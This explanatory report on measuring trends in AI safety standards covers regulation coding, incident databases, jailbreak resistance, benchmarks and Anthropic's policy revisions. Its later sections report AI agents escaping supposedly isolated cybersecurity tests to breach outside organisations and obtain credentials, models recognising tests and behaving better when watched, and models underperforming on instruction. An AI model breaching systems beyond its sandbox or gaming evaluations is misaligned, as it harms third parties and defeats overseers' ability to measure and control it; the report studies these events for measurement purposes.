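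Collections of documents have a related weakness. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (2026) gathers 242 documents from 68 jurisdictions, 95 of them from four jurisdictions in North America. It warns that this spread reflects which documents are available, not how actively governments regulate.

Cross-country scores come closer to measuring the content of laws. Comparitech's *AI legislation* gives 178 countries up to 14 points for features such as fines, a regulatory body and protection against deepfakes. This mostly measures how many subjects the laws cover, so a country could replace a strict rule on deepfakes with a weak one and keep the same score.

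The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses 22 indicators in six areas to assess how prepared 24 countries are. It found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents and near misses. The report says its results are not a ranking. All the data describe the situation on a single date, 31 August 2026, but the organisation plans an annual series, and a second edition with the same indicators could show change.

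Schwab and colleagues provide more legal detail, but they cover twenty "middle powers", a term that normally excludes the United States and China. Their dataset describes duties and penalties, so an analyst would still have to score how strict these are.

### Coding events from July 2023 to December 2026

The table below applies the codebook to the best-known changes up to 2 December 2026. The equal-weight total counts each tightening as +1 and each loosening as −1. The weighted total multiplies each of these scores by the change's legal force and by the rough size of the jurisdiction's economy in trillions of dollars: 30 for the United States, 20 each for the European Union and China, 4 for California and 2 for New York. For example, California's SB 53 is a tightening with a legal force of 3, so it adds 1 × 3 × 4 = 12 points.

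| Date | Change | Direction | Force × market | Equal-weight total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | China regulates generative AI services | +1 | 3 × 20 | 1 | 60 |
| October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | +1 | 2 × 30 | 2 | 120 |
| May 2024 | EU approves its AI Act | +1 | 3 × 20 | 3 | 180 |
| January 2025 | US revokes Order 14110 | −1 | 2 × 30 | 2 | 120 |
| February and June 2025 | UK and US rename their safety institutes | 0 | None | 2 | 120 |
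| March 2025 | China requires labels on AI-generated content | +1 | 3 × 20 | 3 | 180 |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | +1 | 3 × 4 | 4 | 192 |
| December 2025 | US Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws | 0 | 2 × 30 | 4 | 192 |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | +1 | 3 × 2 | 5 | 198 |
| April 2026 | China regulates human-like AI services | +1 | 3 × 20 | 6 | 258 |
| July 2026 | EU delays duties for high-risk systems | −1 | 3 × 20 | 5 | 198 |
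| July 2026 | EU bans AI-generated sexual abuse imagery | +1 | 3 × 20 | 6 | 258 |
| September 2026 | White House accord with six companies | +1 | 1 × 30 | 7 | 288 |
| Not checked | Illinois's SB 315 | Not checked | Not checked | Not counted | Not counted |

Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the federal government. The EU's AI Act is much broader, and its high-risk category includes AI systems used in sensitive decisions such as hiring. According to Stanford HAI, the Act's first bans took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August.

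The EU's amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 and added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The codebook splits this law into two entries because the delay loosened the rules and the bans tightened them.

The White House accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee but is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It therefore has the lowest legal force.

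The renamed institutes score zero because a new name does not by itself change what an institute does. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The international network of such bodies also dropped "safety" from its name. The World Internet Conference reports that the British institute kept testing advanced models and published research on more than 30 systems in December 2025. The American centre has launched a programme on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. To code a loosening, an analyst would need to compare each body's tasks, staff and powers before and after the renaming.

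The totals exclude SB 315 until someone has checked its status and wording. If it turns out to be a binding tightening, it would add 1 to the first total and 3 to the second, given the state's economy of about $1 trillion.

### How the weighting changes the direction

Both totals rise over the full period. China's three entries account for 180 of the 288 weighted points, but its rules on labels and human-like services have little to do with catastrophic risks. The next table therefore also shows narrower selections of entries. One of these, "Rules for advanced models", covers Order 14110 and its revocation, the AI Act, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the accord.

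| Selection | Equal weights | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| All entries since July 2023 | +7 | +288 |
| Rules for advanced models since July 2023 | +4 | +108 |
| United States since July 2023 | +3 | +48 |
| United States since 19 January 2025 | +2 | −12 |
| The same, without the accord | +1 | −42 |

Weighting changes the direction of the trend only for the United States under President Trump's second term. With equal weights, the trend rises because the two state laws and the accord outnumber the one revoked order. With unequal weights, it falls because revoking the federal order subtracts 60 points, while the state laws together add 18 and the accord adds 30. Equal weights also let the accord fully offset the loss of the order, even though the companies had to obey the order and can ignore the accord.

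The weighted fall is fragile because it depends on the market weight given to California's SB 53, which is 4. There is a good case for giving the law the weight of the whole country, since several of the largest developers are based in California and a company that publishes one safety framework can hardly follow it only there. SB 53 would then add 90 points instead of 12, and the American total since January 2025 would rise from −12 to +66.

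Coding Order 14365 as a loosening would have the opposite effect, lowering the American totals since January 2025 to +1 and −72 and the totals for all entries to +6 and +228. These data do not support the claim that governments as a whole have lowered their standards. Whether they support that claim about the United States since January 2025 depends on the coder's choices.

The totals also depend on which events are included. The table leaves out South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, and a broad AI law that Connecticut passed the same year over industry opposition. Both would probably raise the totals. A full study would need to set a rule for which governments and subjects to include, then search all of them.

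### Failed bills and withdrawn rules

A bill that never becomes law should score zero, whether it would have tightened or loosened the rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Coding the other 1,003 as loosenings would show a large fall in standards, even though none of those bills changed the rules.

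Failed attempts to loosen rules are also coded as no change. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill. The vote protected state laws but added no duty, so it scores zero. The EU's decision to withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive also scores zero, because the proposal had never taken effect. A separate log of proposals can track changes in political support.

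A rule that a government adopts and then withdraws needs two entries. In 2024 India issued an advisory telling technology companies to get government approval before launching new AI models, then dropped the requirement within a month, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The time series should show a tightening followed by an equal loosening. A yearly snapshot would miss both changes, and a list of rollbacks would include only the loosening.

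### Postponed duties

When the EU delayed its duties for high-risk AI systems, it postponed protections that were due to start in August 2026 but removed none that were already in effect. An analyst can capture both facts by keeping one series for rules adopted and another for rules in effect.

In the series of adopted rules, the delay scores −1 when it becomes law. The analyst should add the point back when the duties start, or the series will show a temporary delay as a permanent loss. In the series of rules in effect, the delay scores zero, and the rise due in August 2026 does not appear.

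With equal weights, the total for rules in effect by 2 December 2026 was also 7. It excluded the delay, which had lowered the adopted total by a point, but it also excluded the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The weighted total was 342, compared with 288 for rules adopted. The choice of date also affects the comparison by period, because the EU's duties for general-purpose models count towards 2024 in the adopted series and 2025 in the in-effect series.

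### Federal pre-emption of state law

Pre-emption occurs when a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Order 14365 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. But an order cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the main federal attempts to override state laws over the past year were this order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

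The order therefore scores zero until a court or a new law makes a state rule unenforceable. If a state weakens its own law under federal pressure, the analyst should record that change under the state. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 after xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Scoring both the order and Colorado's new law as loosening could count the same loss twice.

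A federal statute would be harder to code because it could raise standards in some states and lower them in others. For example, if three states of equal size had rules with strictness 0, 2 and 4, a federal law with strictness 3 that replaced those rules would raise standards in the first two states and lower them in the third.

| | State A | State B | State C | Average | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
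| Before the federal law | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Federal law replaces all state rules | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Federal law sets only a minimum | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.3 | 4 |

If the federal law replaces all state rules, the average resident gains protection while residents of State C lose some. The strictest rule may matter most for an AI developer that sells one model nationwide, and that rule gets weaker. If the law sets only a minimum, no state loses protection. The Oxford tracker follows the logic of this last case, replacing a state's score with the national one only if the national policy applies across the country and is at least as strict.

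Congress has considered both versions. Roll Call (2026), in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, reported on a House draft in June. The bill introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from adding "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a report that she might proceed without her Republican co-sponsor. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, wrote on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation.

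A temporary ban on new state rules could also keep standards from rising without changing any existing law. Keith quotes a Utah lawmaker who opposes the three-year provision because it could stop states from responding to new risks. A log of legal changes would not show this effect, so an analyst should note how long such a ban lasts and which bills it blocks.

### Laws that replace voluntary promises

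SB 53 and the RAISE Act legally require safety frameworks, which companies first adopted voluntarily. Companies still decide most of what their frameworks say, so the promises in them can become weaker even as they gain legal force.

Suppose a government persuades companies to make ten voluntary promises, then replaces them with six legal duties. Density falls from 10 to 6. Weighted by legal force, the total rises from 10 × 1 = 10 to 6 × 3 = 18. But if the promises have an average strictness of 4 and the duties an average of 2, the total weighted by both legal force and strictness falls from 10 × 1 × 4 = 40 to 6 × 3 × 2 = 36.

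The last calculation assumes that tripling legal force exactly offsets cutting strictness to a third, which nobody has established. A safer report would state separately that the number of duties fell, their legal force rose, and their content became weaker. If a company drops a promise from its own framework after a law passes, that change belongs in the company series, because subtracting it from the government's score would hide the duty the law added.

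### Why counting only reversals guarantees a decline

A series that includes only repeals, delays and weakened rules can never rise. In the main table, only the revocation of Order 14110 and the EU's delay would count. The total would fall to −2 with equal weights and to −120 with the other weights, although the full record rises by 7 and 288. A series that included only new rules would have the opposite fault, rising by 9 and 408.

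Gravey and Jordan (2016), in *Does the European Union have a reverse gear?*, show how large this error can be. They studied 19 EU environmental laws that politicians had openly targeted for cuts, and coded 47 reforms of them as expansion, no change or dismantling. Sixteen of the 19 laws (84%) were dismantled in some respect, yet dismantling was the least common of the three outcomes.

A 2006 reform of the rules on bathing water removed 26 instruments, such as limits on particular pollutants, and added 10. Between 1984 and 2006, the rules on shipping waste lost 4 instruments and gained 30. A list of only the losses across both sets of rules would show 30 cuts and omit 40 additions. Even with the full count, we can't tell whether the bathing water rules became weaker, because one new limit may protect swimmers better than several old ones.

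Reversals can also become more common simply because there are more rules to reverse. If governments repeal 5% of their AI rules each year, a country with 20 rules will repeal one a year, and a country with 100 will repeal five. An analyst should therefore report reversals as a share of the rules in force, and include the original rule in the data whenever they include its reversal. An analyst who adds Colorado's 2026 rewrite, for example, should also add the 2024 law it replaced.

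## Checking against outcomes: incidents and the strength of safeguards

Laws, safety frameworks, staff numbers and days of testing are indicators of what people do, or promise to do, to make AI safer. Outcome indicators measure the results, such as how often AI systems cause harm or how well safeguards withstand attack. Like the dust levels in Wheeler's study of air pollution, outcomes can move in the opposite direction to standards.

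### Why effort and results diverge

Researchers who study hospitals have the same difficulty. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian 2005, a reprint of a 1966 paper) divides the quality of care into structure (such as staff and equipment), process (what doctors do for patients) and outcome (whether patients recover). In AI, safety staff and computing power are structure, and testing a model before release is process.

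Donabedian calls outcomes the "ultimate validators" of care, but he cautions that patients can get better or worse for reasons unrelated to their treatment, some results take decades to appear, and a bad result doesn't show which part of the care failed. Process measures are less conclusive but assess more directly whether doctors practise medicine properly. Structure is the easiest to count, though its link to results is often unclear.

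For example, suppose a hospital loses 2% of its mild cases and 10% of its severe ones, and a tenth of its cases are severe. Its overall death rate is 2.8%. A year later, it loses 1.6% of mild cases and 8% of severe ones, but half its cases are now severe. The overall death rate rises to 4.8% even though care has improved for both groups. Similarly, more capable AI models can raise the rate of incidents even if safeguards have improved.

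Chemical plants and refineries use a similar division. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends two kinds of indicator for every important safeguard. A leading indicator comes from routine checks that people are doing the key safety work. A lagging indicator shows when a safeguard has failed, even if nobody was hurt. The guide warns against relying on failures alone, because they reveal a weakness too late and their severity, from minor to catastrophic, often depends on chance.

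Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, found that the guide uses these two terms inconsistently and that its examples fall into three types. The table applies those types to AI.

| Safeguard | Safety work done | Failures found in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on dangerous answers | Share of planned attack tests completed | Share of test attacks that succeed | Dangerous answers given to real users |
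| Isolation of test environments | Share of environments checked on time | Share of environments with a way out | Models that reach outside systems |
| Protection of model weights | Share of access permissions reviewed on time | Simulated thefts that succeed | Real thefts |

A developer could check every test environment on time and still find that a model could escape from half of them, so a perfect record of safety work doesn't show that a safeguard is strong. Failures found in tests are often the most useful of the three types for AI, because they don't require anyone to be harmed and can happen often enough to calculate a rate.

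Counting the wrong kind of harm is also misleading. Hopkins describes a gas plant at Longford, Australia, that had an excellent record on injuries requiring time off work, but managed its major hazards badly and later exploded. Most injuries at such plants come from falls, vehicles and other everyday dangers, so the injury rate is a poor measure of the risk of an explosion.

### Counting incidents

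The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Human editors review each submission. According to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor instead uses software to search the news in many languages. It counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the database recorded in all of 2025.

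Both collections cover far more than frontier AI. Stanford HAI describes three cases from 2025. In one, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic messages soon after an update that relaxed its safety filters. In the other two, scammers used AI to impersonate a Chinese actor and to copy a bankrupt retailer's website. Only the Grok case bears directly on a frontier developer's standards. A rise in AI fraud, like a rise in falls at a gas plant, is weak evidence about the most severe dangers.

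More use also produces more incidents. If use grows fivefold, from 1 billion conversations to 5 billion, and recorded incidents double from 100 to 200, incidents per billion conversations fall by 60%, from 100 to 40. This rate is better for judging the safeguards, but the total better reflects how much harm people suffer.

Incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database rose by 55% in 2025, so incidents per use fell if use grew by more than that. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* cites two adoption figures: generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, and 88% of surveyed firms use AI. Neither figure measures how much people use AI, so they can't be used to calculate incidents per use.

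Changes in press attention can change the count even if nothing else does. Suppose 500 incidents happen each year, and the press reports 20% of them in the first year and 40% in the second. The recorded number doubles from 100 to 200. If use rises fivefold over the same period, the recorded rate of incidents per use falls by 60%, while the true rate falls by 80%. The database also over-represents English-language news and prominent cases, so wider coverage of other countries would raise its total.

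New disclosure rules can also raise the incident count without any increase in harm. California's SB 53 has required large developers to report serious incidents since January 2026, and any of these reports that become public could add to the count. An analyst should label each entry as a press report, a company announcement or a legally required report, and chart the three groups separately.

Counts by date can also mislead. The database keeps revising its figures for past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). An analyst should therefore take all years from the same download and expect the latest year's count to grow. The OECD monitor's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September but covers breaches of three organisations between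 April and July. Counting entries by date would give one incident in September instead of three in the spring and summer.

Surveys avoid the effects of press coverage. In a survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. Stanford HAI describes this as an increase, but the average number of incidents may not have risen, because the remaining share, which presumably includes organisations with more than five, fell from 28% to 21%.

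### How long safeguards last against experts

A more direct test is to have experts attack a model's safeguards and record how long they take to succeed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. The institute has found one for every system it has tested.

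| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours | About 40 |
| Other harmful content compared with biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Open-weight models compared with closed ones | Not stated | Not stated | 15 |

The last two rows come from *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a user can remove its safeguards and the developer can't repair them later.

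The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the first row as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That wording is too strong for a comparison of two models. The institute calls them only "two leading systems", so they may come from different companies, and it found very large differences between companies' recent models. Some of the 40-fold gap could therefore be a difference between developers rather than a change over time.

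The gap between risk areas is almost as large as the gap between the two models. An average across areas would hide this. Suppose the time needed is 10 minutes in each of five areas. If a developer raises it to 7 hours in one area, the average rises about ninefold, to 92 minutes, even though the safeguards in the other four are no stronger.

These tests are still among the best evidence on standards in practice. The institute compared models' general capability with their resistance to attack and found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. If attacks on a developer's models began to take less time, and the testers had not become more skilled, that would therefore be a strong reason to suspect that the developer had reduced its effort.

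Stronger safeguards don't guarantee less risk, because people may also gain more by breaking them. In one of the institute's studies, people without a scientific background who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. However, an answer that breaks a model's rules may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

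To turn attack times into a trend, testers would need to attack every major model in the same risk areas, with the same access and time limit. If they fail within a 40-hour limit, the result is "more than 40 hours", which survival analysis can handle in the same way as a missing system card. They should also attack an older model again each year to measure how much they have improved. If a model that once took a team 10 minutes now takes 5, part of any fall in the times for new models comes from the testers' improvement.

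### Safety benchmarks as a trend

Benchmarks are cheaper to repeat than expert attacks, but many no longer distinguish between good models. HELM Safety, which tests for problems such as social bias, self-harm and harassment, gives each model a score from 0 to 1. Stanford HAI reports that most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98, while those from 2023 generally score lower. The rise since 2023 is evidence that models behave better on these tests. However, scores that level off near 1 could mean that safety has stopped improving or that the tests have become too easy.

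Scores near the maximum also make important changes look small. On a test where the score is the share of safe answers, a fall from 0.98 to 0.96 doubles the number of unsafe answers. With only 100 questions, that is two extra failures, which could easily be chance.

Testing different models each year can create a false trend. On a leaderboard that measures how often models add false information when they summarise documents, the top models had error rates of 1.3% to 2.9% in one year and 1.8% to 5.4% in the next, but Stanford HAI points out that the second range comes from a different set of models. An analyst should run the old models on the current version of a test before comparing years.

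Developers rarely publish the scores needed for such a comparison. Stanford HAI found that, of seven well-known models, only Claude Opus 4.5 had published results on more than two of nine safety and responsibility benchmarks. Averaging the published scores would favour developers that report only their good results.

Ordinary tests can also miss weaknesses that an attacker would find. AILuminate, a benchmark covering 12 kinds of hazard, has one version for normal use and another for deliberate attacks. Most models scored "good" or "very good" in normal use, but nearly all did worse under attack, some by a full grade or more. The attack results list models only by number, so outsiders can't use them to track a particular developer.

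The most serious problem is that models sometimes detect that they are being tested. Lawrence Chan told Axios that evaluators then have to work out how such a model would behave in the real world. By the time of its report, the UK AI Security Institute had found that models could deliberately underperform when told to, but it had not found any doing so without being told.

Suppose a model behaves badly in 5% of situations but always behaves well when it recognises a test. Its measured failure rate is 5% if it never recognises tests. If a later version recognises 80% of them, the measured rate falls to 1%, even though its behaviour in real use hasn't changed. A published failure rate should therefore come with an estimate of how often the model recognised a test.

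### Models that broke out of tests in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests that should have been isolated from the outside world.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First disclosure | 21 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 |
| When it happened | July, with related behaviour from May | From April |
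| Outside systems entered | Hugging Face and other third parties | Three organisations |
| Isolation | In place, but the models got around it | Wrongly configured |
| Models | Several, mainly an internal research model | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal prototype |
| How the company found out | Internal investigation and contact with Hugging Face | Review of 141,006 past test runs |

One possible explanation is that containment became weaker. Containment did fail in the Anthropic case, because the company had set up the test environments wrongly, but showing that it had weakened would require comparison with an earlier period. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, an analysis by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, reports that Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. If Anthropic published this rate by month,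 readers could see whether the problem was growing.

Stronger models are a more plausible explanation of the OpenAI case than lower standards. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models circumvented the controls meant to isolate them, and that a highly capable research model was the main cause. The same controls might have contained a weaker model. The models were running with reduced safeguards, but that is common in such tests and is not in itself a lowered standard.

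The Anthropic incidents are on record because of better detection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company found them by reviewing records of past tests. The company began that review only after OpenAI's disclosure. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). Similar events in earlier years could easily have gone unrecorded, so the absence of reports from 2024 does not show that none occurred.

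OpenAI's detection was poor. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the breach appeared more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

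OpenAI published more about its incident than Anthropic did in its first post, including a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore can't independently establish how OpenAI handled the warning signs in May and June.

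A developer could separate weaker containment from stronger models by running an old and a new model in copies of both its old and its new test environments, with no connection to real systems. These results are invented:

| Escapes per 1,000 runs | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old environment | 1 | 8 |
| New environment | 1 | 4 |

An incident log would show only that escapes rose from 1 to 4. The full table shows that the new environment halved the new model's escapes, but the model's greater ability more than offset this improvement.

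Neither company has published a comparison like this, so the incidents don't show that containment standards fell, but they do show that both companies' isolation was inadequate for the models they were testing in 2026. Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry-wide pattern.

The incidents may also reveal differences between models that ordinary benchmarks miss. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the three Claude models each behaved differently once there was evidence that their targets were real. One model's behaviour in such a situation is therefore a poor guide to another's, even when the same company made both.

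### Why the absence of a catastrophe says little

Nobody can measure a trend in AI catastrophes if none has happened. When the danger is rare, a clean record is also weak evidence that the safeguards are working.

Statisticians have a simple way to calculate how weak. If an event has probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives at least a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies:

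(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This "rule of three" gives an upper 95% confidence bound. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for samples larger than 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can rule out only a risk above about 3% at this confidence level.

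For AI, the result depends heavily on what counts as a trial. If each year from 2023 to 2026 is one trial without a catastrophe, n is 4, which is too small for the shortcut. The exact formula gives an upper bound of 53% on the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Lowering that bound to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

Counting every conversation as a trial gives the opposite impression, because with 5 billion conversations the bound is less than one in a billion for each. But almost none of those conversations involved someone trying to build a weapon, so nearly all the trials are irrelevant to that danger. The trials are not independent either, because a single flaw can affect every conversation with the same model.

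Larch, the invented company whose model 1,000 people a year try to misuse, can learn little from a year without a serious attack. With no attacks in 1,000 attempts, the rule gives an upper bound on the risk of 3 in 1,000 per attempt, or about three serious attacks a year. Larch's true risk quadrupled, from one serious attack in 2,000 years to one in 500, but the bound was the same in both years because neither had an attack. The chance that both years would pass without a serious attack was 99.75%.

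Treating the upper bound as the best estimate is also a mistake. Suppose a new filter has passed 30 tests without a failure, while an old one is known to fail 5% of the time. The rule's bound for the new filter is about 10%, so a developer who used that figure as an estimate would keep the old filter, even if the new one were much better. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn about such errors in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. They say it is "better to be candid than conservative" and recommend combining the clean record with everything else known about the risk.

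For AI, that other knowledge includes near misses. Hopkins argues that when disasters are too rare to calculate a rate, a company should count the more common events that could lead to one, as refineries do with leaks of dangerous substances. AI developers could count escapes from test environments, successful attacks on filters and attempts to steal model weights. They would need to keep the definitions fixed. They would also need to publish the number of tests along with the number of failures, because a company that stopped looking for escapes would report none.

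## Telling a lowered standard from a revised risk assessment or a better method

A developer that deletes a safeguard from its framework may have decided to accept more risk, learned that the risk is smaller than it thought, or found a more efficient way to provide the same protection. Only the first lowers the standard, but the edit can look the same in all three cases.

### Three reasons to drop the same safeguard

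A framework that works as intended requires safeguards strong enough to meet this condition:

r(c, m) ≤ r*

Here c is the model's capability, m is the set of safeguards, r(c, m) is the estimated risk with those safeguards in place, and r* is the highest risk the developer tolerates. A developer will normally choose the cheapest safeguards that keep r(c, m) at or below r*. At a given capability, the required safeguards can therefore weaken because r* rises, because the estimated risk with the same safeguards falls, or because a cheaper set of safeguards keeps the estimated risk just as low. A fall in the estimate while r* stays the same is a risk reassessment.

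Linden, an invented company, expects 1,000 people a year to ask its model for help with a weapon. With a filter alone, 5% of attempts (50) succeed. Adding identity checks cuts this to 2% (20). Linden estimates that each success has a 1 in 20,000 chance of leading to a serious attack, and it tolerates a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. The filter alone gives a risk of 50 in 20,000, or 1 in 400, which is too high. Adding the checks lowers it to 20 in 20,000, or 1 in 1,000, so Linden's framework requires both.

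A year later, Linden deletes the identity checks from its framework. The table shows three possible reasons.

| | Tolerated yearly risk | Chance that a success leads to an attack | Attempts that succeed | Estimated yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 2% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Linden tolerates more risk | 1 in 400 | 1 in 20,000 | 5% | 1 in 400 |
| Linden revises its estimate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 5% | 1 in 1,000 |
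| Linden builds a better filter | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 2% | 1 in 1,000 |

If the revised estimate is wrong and the old one was right, the true risk is 1 in 400, the same as if Linden had raised its tolerance. An honest mistake like this makes people less safe without lowering the standard.

A developer can also lower its standard by demanding less proof. Suppose Linden's researchers think the chance per success is most likely 1 in 50,000 but could be as high as 1 in 20,000. If the limit must hold even at the high figure, Linden needs the identity checks. If Linden switches to the most likely figure, the filter is enough, even though r* has not changed and there is no new evidence. A coder should record this as a lowered standard, because Linden now runs a risk it used to rule out.

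Anthropic attributed one change in its October 2024 revision to a revised risk assessment and another to a better method. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) records that a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically, because Anthropic had come to believe that this ability, at the level it first considered, did not require them. The company also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, on the grounds that the shorter interval left too little time to improve the tests. But it disclosed that its latest evaluations had missed the three-month deadline by three days, so the revision relaxed a rule the company had just broken.

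The same reasoning applies to tightening. Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, but its tolerance for risk may not have changed.

### Questions for a coder

Outsiders can rarely observe r* or a developer's private estimates, so they have to infer the reason for a change from the circumstances. Six questions help them do this.

| Question | Suggests a reassessment or better method | Suggests a lowered standard |
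|---|---|---|
| Did the developer publish new evidence? | Yes, in a form others can check | No, only a statement of belief |
| Did the evidence come before the change? | Yes, and it supports this particular change | No, or it supports a different change |
| Was a release or a costly safeguard imminent? | No | Yes, and the old rule stood in the way |
| Do revisions go both ways? | Yes, new evidence has also led to stricter rules | No, rules loosen when they start to cost something |
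| Did the developer add a substitute? | Yes, with similar protection against the same danger | No, or it serves a different purpose |
| Did outsiders review the change? | Yes, beforehand and with access to the evidence | No, or only afterwards |

The coder should not add up the answers, because a weak substitute could then make up for a complete lack of evidence. The coder should look for evidence that the danger is smaller in the case of a risk reassessment, and for a test of the old and new safeguards against the same attacks in the case of a better method. A change made just before a release is suspicious but doesn't prove that the standard was lowered, because staff often discover that a rule is badly designed when they first have to follow it. A developer's own explanation can sometimes settle the question, for example if the developer says it will accept more risk because its rivals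 do.

The coder should answer the questions for each clause and choose among "lowered standard", "risk reassessment", "better method" and "cannot be determined". "Cannot be determined" applies when the developer has given a plausible reason for the change but no evidence to test it. The clause still counts as changed. If a company loosens ten clauses, and the coder finds three lowered standards, two reassessments and five that cannot be determined, then between 30% and 80% of the loosened clauses are lowered standards.

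### What Anthropic's version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known disputed case. In its first framework, the company committed to pausing training or delaying releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The summary of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless the company had measures to keep the risk acceptable.

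Under an exception to that promise, Anthropic could at first loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

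In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay development or release in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

- Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
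- Strong evidence shows that every competitor at that level can make such an argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

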